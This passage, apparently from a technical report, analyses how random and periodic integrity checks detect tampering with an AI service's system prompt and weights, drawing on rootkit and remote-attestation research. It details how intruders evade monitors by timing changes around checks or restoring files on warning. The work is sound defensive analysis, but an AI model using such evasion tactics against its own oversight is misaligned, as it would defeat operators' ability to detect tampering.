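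where e is about 2.718. For the ten-minute change this is 1 − e^(−1/6), or 15.4 percent. The times between checks then follow what is called an exponential distribution. A monitor can draw such an interval by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and waiting −T × ln(u) minutes. A draw of 0.9 gives a wait of 6 minutes, 0.5 gives 42 minutes, and 0.05 gives three hours.

The exponential schedule is memoryless, so the chance of a check in the next ten minutes is 15.4 percent whether the last check was a second ago or three hours ago. A complete record of past checks therefore doesn't help an intruder predict the next one, and no starting time is safer than any other.

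Against an intruder who doesn't know the schedule, fixed checks are slightly better, with a 16.7 percent chance of detection. Both schedules make the same number of checks on average, but random checks sometimes bunch together. About 1.2 percent of ten-minute periods contain two or more, and the extra checks are wasted. Random timing therefore lowers the chance of detection by 1.3 percentage points against an intruder who doesn't know the schedule, but raises it by 15.4 points against one who does.

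The chance of detection rises quickly if the intruder repeats the change. Twelve ten-minute changes add up to two hours of exposure, and the chance that at least one check catches one of them is 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5 percent. A single two-hour change is just as likely to be caught, because with exponential intervals only the total exposure time matters. Somebody who swaps the system prompt for ten minutes a day will be caught after six days on average.

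Exposure also adds up across machines if each machine has an independent schedule. If the intruder makes the ten-minute change on five hosts at once, the chance that the monitor catches it on at least one is 1 − e^(−5/6), or 56.5 percent. If the monitor checks all five at the same moment, the chance falls back to 15.4 percent.

A single short change on a single host still usually escapes detection. To catch a ten-minute change 95 percent of the time, the monitor would have to check every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average, which for a large model would take up about a third of the disk's reading time. A different kind of monitor, which records every write as it happens, would avoid the timing problem. Also, d is how long the file is altered, which may be much shorter than how long the service misbehaves. If the service reads its system prompt only when it starts, the intruder can restore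 the file 30 seconds after a restart, and the altered prompt stays in memory until the next one. An hourly random check then has a 0.8 percent chance of catching the change.

### Why a little randomness is not enough

An operator might try to fix an hourly schedule by moving each check a few minutes earlier or later, but this helps little. If the interval is equally likely to be any length from 50 to 70 minutes, the intruder can't predict the next check exactly but knows that none will come in the first 50 minutes after the last one. A ten-minute change that begins just after a check is as safe from detection as before. Even a 55-minute change begun then has only a 25 percent chance of being detected, since a check could come only in its last five minutes.

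Drawing the interval uniformly from 0 to 120 minutes removes the guaranteed gap, but the safest time for an intruder is still just after a check. A ten-minute change that begins then has an 8.3 percent (10/120) chance of detection, about half the figure for the exponential schedule. The risk rises as time passes without a check, and after 110 minutes a check within the next ten is certain. An intruder who can tell when checks happen will therefore start right after one.

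The table compares these schedules. The last two columns apply to a lasting change, which the intruder makes at a random moment and never undoes.

| Intervals | Ten-minute change begun at a random moment | Ten-minute change begun just after a check | Average delay in finding a lasting change | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 minutes | 16.7% | 0% | 30 min | 60 min |
| 50 to 70 minutes | 16.7% | 0% | 30 min | 70 min |
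| 0 to 120 minutes | 16.0% | 8.3% | 40 min | 120 min |
| Exponential, average 60 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 60 min | no limit |
| Same, but never over 180 | 16.2% | 15.4% | 51 min | 180 min |

The first column of percentages shows why it is easy to miss the weakness of varying check times only slightly. An operator who tests the monitor by making changes at random moments will measure about 16 percent for every schedule in the table. The results differ between schedules only when the person making the changes knows when the last check took place.

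### The cost in delay

Random intervals make the monitor slower to find lasting changes. The average delay is 30 minutes if checks run every 60 minutes, but 60 minutes if the intervals are exponentially distributed with the same average. This is because long intervals take up more of the day than short ones, so a change is more likely to begin during a long one. The average delay equals the average squared interval divided by twice the average interval.

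Some delays are much longer than the average. The chance of going more than four hours without a check is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent. Such a delay would hardly matter if a lasting change affected all 300 of an operator's machines, because one of them would be checked within seconds. But a single machine with a harmful prompt may give thousands of bad answers in four hours.

A maximum interval limits this delay. The monitor draws an exponential interval as before but never waits longer than 180 minutes, so no lasting change can go unchecked for more than three hours. About 5 percent of draws reach the limit, which reduces the average interval from 60 to 57 minutes and increases the number of checks by about 5 percent.

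The limit does not give an intruder a period guaranteed to be free of checks. Once 175 minutes have passed since the last check, the intruder knows that another will come within five minutes, but this only helps them avoid a bad time to act. After that check, the monitor draws a new exponential interval, and the chance of a check in the next ten minutes is 15.4 percent again.

A minimum interval has the opposite effect, because it guarantees a period with no checks. Operators may need one anyway, since a monitor can't start reading the weights again until it has finished the previous check. Suppose the monitor always waits five minutes and then adds an exponential interval that averages 55. A ten-minute change that begins just after a check can be caught only in its last five minutes. The chance of catching it is 8.7 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for a purely exponential interval with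 the same 60-minute average. The minimum should therefore be as short as the hardware allows.

### Choosing at random what to read

The monitor can also save time by reading only part of the files and choosing that part at random. With a Merkle tree, it can do this even within a single file of weights. If an intruder has altered m of N blocks and the monitor draws s blocks, with every draw made from the full set, the chance of drawing at least one altered block is

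1 − (1 − m/N)^s

The part in brackets is the chance that one draw misses, and the monitor fails only if all s draws miss. If the intruder has altered 1 percent of the 100,000 one-megabyte blocks in a 100-gigabyte file, 300 draws will include an altered block 95 percent of the time. At two gigabytes a second, reading those 300 blocks takes 0.15 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for the whole file.

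The odds of detection depend on the share of altered blocks, so sampling works best against large changes. Retraining a whole model usually alters numbers throughout the file, and a single draw would probably expose it. If only one block differs, 300 draws find it 0.3 percent of the time, and the monitor needs about 69,000 draws for an even chance of finding it. Never drawing the same block twice would cut this to 50,000. Reading the whole file would take only twice as long as those 50,000 draws and would be certain to find the change.

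A two-kilobyte system prompt fits in a single block, as do most configuration files, so a monitor that samples blocks at random from the whole deployment will almost never check them. Reading every small file takes very little time, so it makes sense to do that at each check and sample only the weights.

When each check reads a random fraction f of the files, a check that comes during a change to one file finds it with probability f. Over the whole period, the chance of detection falls to

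1 − e^(−f × d/T)

An hourly check that reads a tenth of the files catches a ten-minute change to one file 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent for a full check. But the smaller check takes about a tenth as much work, so the monitor could run one every six minutes, which would bring the chance back to 15.4 percent for the same total amount of reading.

For a change that affects several files, many small checks are better than a few full ones. Suppose the intruder alters ten files for ten minutes, and the monitor checks every six minutes on average and includes each file with probability one tenth. Each check has a 65 percent chance of including at least one altered file, and the chance of detection over the ten minutes is 66 percent. A full check every hour on average would still catch the change only 15.4 percent of the time. Each check has some fixed overhead, such as the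 time to connect and verify the manifest's signature, which limits how small an operator can make the checks.

Reading all of a large disk or memory takes time. If the monitor reads it in a known order, malicious code can evade detection by moving from a part that hasn't been read yet to one that has. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) explains a defense for small devices called SMARM, which divides the memory into n blocks and hashes all of them in a secret random order that changes with each sweep.

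If the code stays in one place, the sweep is certain to find it, so the code is most likely to escape if it moves to another block after every reading. With n blocks, each reading then has a one in n chance of finding the code, which survives the whole sweep with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37 percent when n is large. Seven sweeps, each in a new order, reduce the chance of escape to less than one in a thousand.

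These odds hold only if the malicious code learns how many blocks the device has read but not which ones. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, explains that code that knows which blocks have been read only has to avoid detection on the first, since it can then hide in a block that won't be read again, and that code that knows which block comes next can always avoid detection. The order therefore has to stay in storage that other software can't read. For 100,000 blocks it takes up about 210 kilobytes, which is very little for a server but more than many small devices have. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon propose versions that need much less protected storage but run longer and use more energy.

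### Inspection games

Choosing when to check a system resembles a Cold War problem in arms control. A country that signs a treaty can expect only a limited number of inspections, and it may wait to break the treaty until it thinks none is coming. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) treated this as a game between an inspector and a possible violator. His examples included a military production line and the seismic events that inspectors might examine under a nuclear test ban. He worked out the best sampling plans for a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events.

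A two-hour example shows the reasoning. The monitor can make only one check, in either the first hour or the second. The intruder wants to run altered files for one full hour but may choose to do nothing. The intruder gains 1 point for succeeding, loses 1 point if detected, and gets 0 for doing nothing. At the end of the first hour, the intruder can tell whether the check has happened.

If the monitor always checks in the same hour, the intruder uses the other and gains the full point. Suppose instead that the monitor checks in the first hour with probability p.

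- An intruder who acts in the first hour succeeds with probability 1 − p and fails with probability p, so the average gain is 1 − 2p.
- An intruder who waits can act safely in the second hour if the check has already happened, and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is p.

The intruder will choose the plan with the larger average gain, so the monitor does best by making the two gains equal, which happens when p is one third. The intruder then gains an average of one third of a point with either plan. The monitor should save its check for the second hour two times out of three, because using it early leaves the rest of the period unguarded.

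The result changes if the intruder can't tell whether the first hour's check took place. The monitor can then toss a coin to choose between the two hours. Acting in either hour succeeds half the time and fails half the time, for an average gain of 0, so the intruder has no reason to act. In this example, hiding whether a check has happened removes the intruder's last advantage.

A limit of one check per shift or 24 per day has the same weakness as the visible check in this example. Once the monitor has used its last check of the day, anyone who has counted them knows there won't be another until midnight. The exponential schedule avoids this because it has no daily quota. Some days will have 15 checks and others 35, so the operator needs enough spare disk capacity for the busy days.

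### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a longer contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a shared resource, such as a server or a secret key. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move has a cost. Players find out who is in control only when they move. Each player tries to maximize their total time in control while keeping the cost of their moves as low as possible.

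The defender's move in FlipIt is stronger than a file check. It ends the attacker's control even if the defender never learns of the attack, while a check only finds a change that is present at that moment. The closest equivalent for an AI service is replacing a running server with a fresh copy built from the approved files. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to replacing virtual machines in this way, resetting passwords, changing keys and auditing cloud services.

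The table assumes that the defender resets a server once an hour on average, that breaking in again takes resources the attacker values as much as 20 minutes of control, and that an attacker who lacks information breaks in at regular intervals. It shows the attacker's best result, which is time in control minus 20 minutes per break-in, as a share of total time.

| Defender's resets | Attacker knows nothing about their timing | Attacker knows when past resets happened |
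|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 60 minutes | 18% | 67% |
| Exponential, average 60 minutes | 30% | 30% |

If resets come at fixed times, an informed attacker breaks in again immediately after each one and keeps control for almost the whole hour, with each break-in taking effort equivalent to 20 minutes of control. The attacker never knows whether the last break-in is still working when the intervals between resets are exponentially distributed. The best plan is then to break in again every 71 minutes, which gives control for 58 percent of the time, or 30 percent after subtracting the effort. Adapting to past resets doesn't help, because they carry no information about the next one.

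The fixed schedule is clearly better against an attacker who knows nothing about its timing, because that attacker wastes many moves by breaking in shortly before a reset. So, as with file checks, the choice between periodic and random resets depends on what the defender thinks the attacker can find out, but in this example the defender loses more by guessing wrong in either direction. An operator who can't rule out that an intruder has watched the schedule should choose the exponential schedule.

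The defender can also make attacks pointless by resetting more often. A break-in lasts until the next reset. If the times between resets are exponentially distributed with an average of 15 minutes, a break-in gives the attacker about 15 minutes of control on average at most, but takes effort equivalent to 20 minutes of control. An attacker who weighs only control time against effort would give up. Frequent resets are less likely to deter an attacker who needs just a few minutes, for example to copy a private key, because what they gain depends little on how long control lasts.

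### PowerAlert

Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders (2017), in *POWERALERT*, adapted FlipIt to integrity checks, where the intruder tries to hide at the right moments. They built a small external box based on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. At random times, the box sends the host a newly generated program that hashes a random selection of the kernel's memory. The box also measures the current the processor draws. If the intruder redirects the program to a clean copy of the kernel, the extra instructions make the hashing take longer, which the box detects from the longer current signal.

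The intruder's remaining option is to restore the original kernel for a while and hope that the check comes during that time. Fawaz and colleagues prove that if the intervals between checks are independent random draws from the same distribution, the intruder's best reply is to hide with a fixed period. They argue that a waiting time that is best at one moment must also be best at any other. They leave finding the best period to future work.

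The argument is convincing for exponential intervals, where knowing when past checks happened doesn't help the intruder. It seems to fail for some other distributions, because the model lets the intruder observe the checks. With intervals of 50 to 70 minutes, an intruder could stay active for 50 minutes after each check and then hide until the next one ended. This intruder would be active five sixths of the time, and no check would catch them. By contrast, an intruder who hid on a fixed cycle and ignored the checks would eventually be active during one.

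Fawaz and colleagues then simulated ten days of play with exponential checks. They varied the average interval between checks from one to three minutes and the intruder's cycle from 30 seconds to five minutes. The intruder planned to hide for half of each cycle. More frequent checks raised the chance of detection. Intruders with longer cycles were harder to catch, but they also spent more time hiding, up to 70 percent of the total. This exceeded the planned half partly because a check that began just before the end of a hiding period sometimes forced the intruder to stay hidden longer. One paragraph of the article links the 70 percent figure to the slowest checks, but the next links it to the fastest.

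This result is useful even when detection fails, because an intruder who has to restore the approved kernel 70 percent of the time can do harm only during the other 30 percent. In an AI service under the same constraint, an altered system prompt would reach fewer than a third of the users it could have reached.

A single check is very unlikely to detect a change, however, because it reads only 2,331 bytes out of about 200 megabytes of kernel memory. That gives it roughly one chance in 90,000 of reading a particular altered byte. With a check every minute on average, an intruder who changed one byte and never hid would face 14,400 checks in ten days and have about a 15 percent chance of being detected. After a year, the chance would be 99.7 percent. Hiding half the time would lower these figures to 8 and 95 percent.

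Fawaz and colleagues defend the low coverage by noting that the attacks they consider last months or years. That argument is reasonable for a spy who needs permanent access to the kernel, but it applies much less to someone who wants to alter an AI service for one afternoon.

Because the samples are small, each check pauses all other work on the host for only about 0.9 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to the amount read, a check that covered 1 percent of the kernel would pause the machine for about 0.8 seconds. Checks of that size would find the altered byte after 100 minutes on average instead of two months, but few operators would accept such a pause every minute.

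### What a random schedule needs

These odds hold only if the intruder can't find out when the next check will come, so the monitor needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. Fawaz and colleagues assume a true random number generator inside their external box. An ordinary software generator is not good enough. The one behind Python's standard "random" module, for example, is predictable to anyone who has seen 624 of its 32-bit outputs. A secure generator can also fail if the programmer seeds it with the time of day in seconds, because an intruder has only 86,400 possible values to try. Python's "secrets" module, which uses the operating system's secure generator, avoids both mistakes.

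The schedule must also be protected from the intruder. If the check runs as a scheduled task on the host, an intruder with administrator rights can see when it will next run or cancel it. In a data center, a separate machine can hold the schedule, but a small remote device may have no reliable connection to one. Two designs from 2017 put the schedule in protected hardware on the device itself.

In *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017), the device measures its own memory and stores the results, which a verifier collects later. Each record contains the time, the hash of the memory and a code that the device computes from both with a secret key that only the protected measurement program can use. Malware can delete or damage the records but can't forge them, so they can stay in ordinary memory.

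After each measurement, the device sets its timer for the next one. For irregular intervals, Carpent and colleagues suggest the rule

next interval = x mod (U − L) + L

where x is the output of a secure random number generator that starts from the secret key, and L and U are the lower and upper limits. The timer is protected so that malware can't read it. The verifier has the same key, so it can work out when each measurement should have happened and notice if one is absent.

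This rule spreads the intervals evenly between the two limits, so every check is followed by a gap of at least L. On a slow device, malware can easily tell when the gap begins, because no other software runs during a measurement, and measuring ten kilobytes of memory takes about seven seconds on an 8-megahertz processor. Drawing the intervals from an exponential distribution instead, with a maximum interval, would remove most of this weakness without new hardware.

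The device also needs a clock that software can't set. Otherwise malware could be present during a measurement, delete the record, turn the clock back and leave. The device, now clean, would later produce a valid record for the same time, and the verifier would see no sign of the malware.

Separating measurement from collection allows very frequent checks without constant contact. In a test with ten megabytes of memory on a faster device, a measurement took 286 milliseconds, while sending the stored records took 0.015 milliseconds. But the operator can't learn of a change until the next collection. If a device measures itself every ten minutes on average and the verifier collects the records every six hours, an hour-long change is almost certain to appear in a record, but the operator will learn of it about three hours later on average. A chatbot can do harm within those hours, so its records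 would have to be collected frequently as well.

Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni (2017), in *SeED*, removed the verifier's request for a different reason. An attacker can overwhelm a small device with fake requests, each of which starts a resource-intensive measurement. In SeED the device starts its own checks and sends the reports unprompted. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an intruder may control the device itself. According to Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Remote Attestation at the Internet of Things Scale*, SeED addresses this with a separate trigger circuit, which starts the check at unpredictable times, and a reliable clock that shows when each report was made.

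Even a random schedule fails if an intruder gets warning of a check. Many checkers log in to the host, copy a program to it and then start reading the disk. An intruder who watches for the login has several seconds to restore a two-kilobyte system prompt, which takes a few milliseconds. The guaranteed gap then makes no difference, because the intruder can stay active until the warning comes. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping the connection open at all times and reading the small, sensitive files first. If the host is a virtual machine, a better solution is to take a snapshot of its disk from the layer below and hash the snapshot. The snapshot records every file at one moment, so restoring a file afterwards doesn't help the intruder.

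The monitor must also raise an alarm for every check that doesn't take place. Otherwise, the intruder can block each check and take their time restoring the files. Carpent and colleagues call missing records "self-incriminating" for this reason. But in a longer article, *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement* (2018), they consider devices that sometimes have to cancel a measurement to do urgent work, and suggest that the verifier could accept a limited number of missing records in a row. If the limit is two, malware can cancel two measurements, leave before the third and return after it, which would let it be present about two thirds of the time without breaking the rule.

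A strict rule produces false alarms. If 300 hosts each have 24 checks a day and network faults stop 1 percent of the checks, the operator gets 72 alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. An immediate retry removes most of these alarms, but the failed attempt may have warned the intruder. The retry should therefore read a snapshot, or the operator should replace the host with a fresh copy before it handles any more requests.

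## 2012–2020: experiments on changes that are undone before the next check

From 2012 onwards, several research groups measured how often periodic checks catch a change that is soon undone. Most studied the memory of a running kernel instead of files on a disk, because a rootkit can alter kernel memory and restore it within milliseconds. The timing problem is the same for files. The groups also tried to get around it, either by reading a small part at a time so that checks could run more often, or by recording every write so that the timing of the checks no longer mattered.

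### Vigilare

Hyungon Moon and colleagues in South Korea presented Vigilare in 2012, and *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) gives the full results. Vigilare is a device that monitors the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and main memory. It raises an alarm when it detects a write to the parts of the kernel that should never change after startup. Any write to those parts is suspicious, so the device doesn't need to hash anything.

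For comparison, the group built a second monitor modeled on Copilot, the plug-in card from 2004. This monitor copied about one megabyte of kernel memory at fixed intervals and hashed the copy. Its own processor took about five seconds to compute each hash, so the group added a circuit that took 1.3 milliseconds.

They then wrote a small rootkit that altered the kernel's table of system calls and restored it after a set time, between 10 milliseconds and one second. They made 500 of these changes, and Vigilare detected all of them. The table shows the hashing monitor's results, the chance of detection under the d/T rule, and the chance if the intervals between checks had been exponentially distributed with the same average.

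| Interval | Length of change | Caught in the test | d/T rule | Exponential intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | under 50 ms | at most 5% | under 5% | under 5% |
| 1 second | 500 ms | about 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 50 ms | over 50 ms | all | 100% | over 63% |

The results fit the rule well. They also show a disadvantage of random timing. Fixed checks every 50 milliseconds can't miss a change that lasts 60 milliseconds, but checks at exponentially distributed intervals with the same average would miss it 30 percent of the time. An operator who can check at intervals shorter than the shortest harmful change should never let an interval exceed the length of that change.

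The rootkit didn't time its changes to avoid the checks, however, so the test doesn't cover the situation that random timing is meant for.

Moon rejects random intervals because some checks would come too close together to find anything new and others would leave long gaps. Both points are true of exponential intervals. But Moon didn't test a random schedule, and also notes that an intruder can't clean up just before each check if the checks are unpredictable. A very short change can still fall between two checks by luck.

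Hash checks every 50 milliseconds reduced the host's memory performance by 17.5 percent on average and by about 40 percent in the worst case. With more than a second between checks, the loss was about 0.5 percent. Vigilare caused no visible loss, because it only read signals that were already on the bus. A later version could also block a forbidden write before it reached memory. This added one clock cycle to each memory access, which already took 12, but the hardware could usually hide the delay by overlapping accesses.

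Vigilare can miss changes that never reach the bus. Many processors keep recently used data in a cache and write it back to main memory only later, so an intruder could make a change in the cache and undo it before it reaches the bus. The processor in the main prototype sent every write straight to memory, so the problem didn't arise in these tests, but it would on most servers.

### Writes to data that may legitimately change

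Vigilare's rule works only for parts of kernel memory that should never change. Of ten Linux rootkits that Moon analyzed, eight altered such parts, but the other two altered only data that the kernel updates during normal operation.

*KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to this kind of data with a device that reads the new value of each write as well as its address. Some kernel pointers should only hold one of a few values, so the device keeps a list of those values and ignores any write that matches one. For other data, the device runs a program to check the change. When the kernel's list of loaded modules changes, for example, the program examines the new module.

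A rootkit that arrives as a kernel module often removes itself from the kernel's list of loaded modules as soon as it has loaded. Lee and colleagues loaded such a module 100 times. A monitor that read the start of the list 1,000 times a second caught 4 of the 100 changes. At its maximum speed, more than 10,000 readings a second, it caught 70. KI-Mon caught all 100. The chance of catching a change is its duration divided by the time between readings (d/T), so a 4 percent detection rate with readings one millisecond apart means that each change lasted roughly 40 microseconds.

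In *GRIM*, Koromilas, Vasiliadis and colleagues made periodic checks faster still by using an ordinary graphics card to read a desktop computer's kernel memory. At 9,000 or more readings a second, the card detected all 100 self-hiding modules. It could monitor about 8,000 eight-byte values at that rate, which used up to 17 percent of the computer's memory bandwidth. Monitoring 512 values, enough to cover the system call table, used 1 percent.

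Koromilas and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on the 70 percent in the earlier test, but the two tests were probably not equally hard. At 9,000 readings a second, readings are 111 microseconds apart, so the changes on the desktop computer must have lasted about that long to be caught every time. That is almost three times the estimated duration of the changes that Lee and colleagues made. The graphics card also can't do any other work while it monitors, so an AI server would need an extra one, though a cheap card could watch about 2,000 values.

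KI-Mon waits 30 milliseconds after a module loads, then checks whether it has disappeared from the module list while its code is still in memory. An attacker who knew this could evade the check by keeping a rootkit in the list for a second before hiding it. Lee and colleagues suggest several follow-up checks at random times, such as one within the first five seconds and another between 5 and 20 seconds after loading. A rootkit would then have to stay visible for longer, which makes hiding less useful.

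The device can also lose events. It queues up to 16 writes for examination and drops any that arrive while the queue is full. An intruder might exploit this by causing a burst of harmless writes just before a malicious one. Any recorder of this kind should therefore raise an alarm when its queue overflows.

### Checking a small part at a time

Operators who can't add hardware can still check more often if each check covers less. In *Hello rootKitty*, Gadaleta, Nikiforakis and colleagues (2014) put a monitor in the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines. In their tests, the monitor protected 15,000 pieces of kernel data of 128 bytes each. It hashed 100 of them each time the virtual machine switched processes, because the hypervisor already takes control of the processor at that moment.

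The monitor checks an altered piece at most 149 switches after the change, which took about six seconds on a normally loaded machine. If an intruder alters one piece for a second without knowing which pieces will be checked next, the monitor therefore has about a one in six chance of catching the change.

The monitor goes through the pieces in a fixed order. Gadaleta and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit because the intruder can't see the order, but they suggest shuffling it as a further precaution. Shuffling seems worthwhile because an intruder could set up an identical virtual machine elsewhere, make test changes on it and work out the order from the alarms.

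A web server handled 1.5 percent fewer requests per second with the monitor running. A set of standard computing tasks took 162.4 seconds on average instead of 161.6, an increase of 0.5 percent, which the article misprints as 0.005 percent. Creating a new process took 41 percent longer, so the slowdown depends heavily on what the machine does. The protection does too, because a machine that runs a single model server for weeks may switch processes much less often than the test machine did. In that case, a timer would be a more reliable trigger.

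*EPA-RIMM* (Delgado and Karavanic, 2018) splits up checks for a different reason, to avoid stopping the machine for too long at once. Its monitor runs in System Management Mode, a protected mode of Intel and AMD processors that software on the host can't enter or inspect. The whole machine stops while the processor is in this mode. Long stops can make programs and device drivers fail, and an Intel testing tool warns if one exceeds 150 microseconds. Earlier monitors of this type stopped the machine for 5 to 40 milliseconds at a time.

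Delgado and Karavanic divided 9 megabytes of kernel code into small pieces and hashed 22 pieces a second on a low-powered test board. The table shows the effect of piece size.

| Size of piece | Number of pieces | Length of each stop | Total stopped time | Time to cover all the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KB | 1,152 | 0.49 ms | 0.6 s | 52 s |
| 2 KB | 4,608 | 0.29 ms | 1.3 s | 209 s |
| 0.5 KB | 18,432 | 0.24 ms | 4.4 s | 838 s |

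Every stop has a fixed overhead of roughly 0.22 milliseconds, mainly for entering and leaving the mode and decrypting the request. Cutting the pieces from 8 kilobytes to half a kilobyte therefore halves the length of each stop but makes the full check 16 times slower. Even with the largest pieces, the check has only a 19 percent chance of catching a ten-second change to one piece.

Splitting the check made each stop shorter but didn't reduce the overall slowdown. When the monitor hashed 22 pieces of 8 kilobytes each second, a data-caching program lost 5 percent of its speed and a database lost 4 percent. Delgado and Karavanic also tried hashing two one-megabyte pieces each second, a rate that would cover all the code in under five seconds. The two programs slowed by about the same amount, 6 and 4 percent. An operator whose software can tolerate longer stops could therefore check far more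 code each second for a similar loss of speed.

The intruder can also notice the stops by using software on the host to compare its clock with another machine's and find that time is missing. This shows when a check took place but not which piece it covered, so a monitor of this type should choose its pieces at random as well as its times. The test used a fixed rate, but Delgado and Karavanic intended a finished system to vary it.

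### Changes made during a check

The result of a check can be out of date by the time the check finishes. Delgado and Karavanic describe a piece of data that a monitor reads in four parts. After the monitor has read the first three, an intruder alters the second. The monitor reads the fourth part, finds that it matches, and reports that all the data is unchanged. It can't detect the change until it reads the second part again.

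Malicious code that moves to a part the monitor has already read can even be present during the whole check without causing a mismatch.

Ordinary updates can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If the operator installs a new release while the monitor is still reading the weights, the monitor will read some old files and some new ones, and the result won't match either manifest.

The simplest solution is to stop all other software during the check. This is often impractical for small devices that have to react quickly, such as those that control machinery. An 8-megahertz chip needs about half a second to hash just 4 kilobytes. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) examined alternatives, including locking the memory against changes during a check and reading it in shuffled order.

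*Remote attestation of IoT devices via SMARM* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2018) describes the shuffled method, SMARM. Because the reading order is secret, the device can return to its other work after each block. The chance that moving code escapes detection is 37 percent after one pass, 14 percent after two and 5 percent after three. Seven passes bring it below 0.1 percent but take seven times as long as one.

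The verifier, which runs on another machine, also has to know the order, because hashing the same blocks in a different order gives a different result. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon explain that the device derives the order from a secret key and the random number in the verifier's request. The verifier has the same key, so it can repeat the shuffle and compute the expected hash.

The 37 percent escape rate is the worst case, since larger code is easier to catch. Code that fills two blocks would escape a pass roughly 14 percent of the time. Smaller blocks therefore improve detection and shorten the interruptions, but they lengthen the secret order, which has to fit into protected storage.

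SMARM works against code that moves around during a check. It does not detect code that deletes itself when the check begins, or that finished its work and deleted itself beforehand.

### RATA's case against relying on timing

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, argue that no schedule of checks properly handles code that is installed and later removed. "TOCTOU" is short for "time of check, time of use", the gap between checking something and using it. In one of their examples, a verifier checks a set of electricity meters once a day. Malware could falsify the readings for most of the day and restore the approved program just before the check.

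Checking at random times does not necessarily help, because malware that detects the verifier's request arriving over the network can erase itself before the device measures its memory.

In ERASMUS, Carpent and colleagues avoided this warning by letting a protected timer on the device start each measurement. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon reply that it would take far too many measurements to catch every fast change. They assume that the fastest malware can infect the device, do its work and erase itself within one million processor cycles, or an eighth of a second at 8 megahertz. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To leave the malware no room, the gap between measurements has to be shorter than one million cycles, so measuring takes up at least

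3.6 / (3.6 + 1) = 78 percent

of the processor's time. Random intervals don't reduce this figure, because even the longest gap has to be shorter than the fastest attack.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every change must be caught. Suppose the device spends 10 percent of its time on measurements, at random times that malware can't predict. The average gap is then 32.4 million cycles, and a change that lasts one million cycles has a 3 percent chance of being caught. Malware that needs to run only once will probably go undetected. If it has to return every day, there is a 95 percent chance of catching it within 97 days. That might be acceptable for an electricity meter, since a thief gains little from a single false reading, but it would be a poor defense for a device that can open a valve.

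### A record of the last write

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose an alternative, RATA, which adds a small circuit to the device. One version is for devices with a reliable clock.

1. The circuit watches the signals that show when anything writes to program memory, and at which address.
2. If a write occurs, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved part of that memory. Software can read the stored time, but the device restarts at once if software tries to change it.
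3. When the verifier sends a request, the device computes a code from its program memory, the verifier's random number and a secret key. The stored time is part of the memory, so the code covers it too.
4. The verifier checks that the code is correct for the approved program, and that the stored time is no later than the last authorized update.

If malware has erased itself, the program's content passes the check, but the time of the last write still shows that the program was changed, because erasing the malware is also a write and updates the recorded time.

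Many cheap devices have no reliable clock. On these, the circuit records that a write has happened, then stores the random number from the verifier's next request. Suppose the verifier sends 5170 on Monday, just after an authorized update, and the device stores it. On Tuesday the verifier sends 8823, but nothing has changed, so the device still reports 5170. That night, malware runs for a minute and erases itself. On Wednesday the verifier sends 2046, and the device stores and reports that number. The verifier learns that something wrote to program memory between Tuesday's request and Wednesday's, but not exactly when.

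This works only if the device can tell that a request comes from the verifier. Otherwise the malware could send the device a request containing 5170 after erasing itself, and the old number would be back by Wednesday. The verifier must also never use the same number twice.

The record makes later checks much faster. Once the verifier has confirmed the whole program, it only needs to check that nothing has written to program memory since. The device can then compute its code from the 32-byte record alone, which takes the same time whether the program fills 4 kilobytes or 60. For 4 kilobytes, this is about ten times faster than a full measurement. If the record has changed, the device has to measure everything again.

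The circuit adds less than 5 percent to the logic of a small processor, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon used formal verification to prove that their design behaves as specified. But it shows only that a write took place, not whether the write was harmful. Every restart also updates the record, in case somebody has reprogrammed the chip through a cable. The verifier must therefore account for each authorized update and restart, or it will raise false alarms.

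### From small devices to servers

RATA suits devices with at most 64 kilobytes of memory, which run programs directly from where they are stored. A server copies code from a disk into main memory, and an AI service also copies its weights to graphics processors, so a record of writes to one of these places doesn't show changes in the others. RATA also ignores changes to data, because the devices it protects can't run code from data memory. In an AI service, the system prompt and the weights are data, so an intruder may not need to change any code.

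Devices like Vigilare are just as hard to transfer. Koromilas and colleagues point out that modern processors contain their own memory controller, so a device that listens to memory traffic would need a custom processor. The prototypes were also small. Vigilare watched about one megabyte of the kernel, and Moon notes that this part may be larger on desktop computers.

The relation between the length of a check and the length of a change holds for machines of any size, and it is often more favorable on a server. If a full check of the weights takes 66 seconds, catching every change that lasts ten minutes takes about 10 percent of the disk's time. Reading 10 megabytes of code, prompts and settings takes only 5 milliseconds, so checking them every 30 seconds uses less than 0.02 percent of the disk's time. Catching a prompt that is altered for only 50 milliseconds while the service restarts raises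 that share to 9 percent. These figures assume that the intruder gets no warning of a check.

An intruder who knows the longest possible gap between checks can undo each change just before that much time has passed. Checks at random times within that limit may still catch one of these changes, and the chance of catching at least one grows with each new change. Random checks need no special hardware, so operators can run them on existing machines. They also find any lasting change before long, even if the file was already wrong when the machine started, which a tool that records writes would miss.

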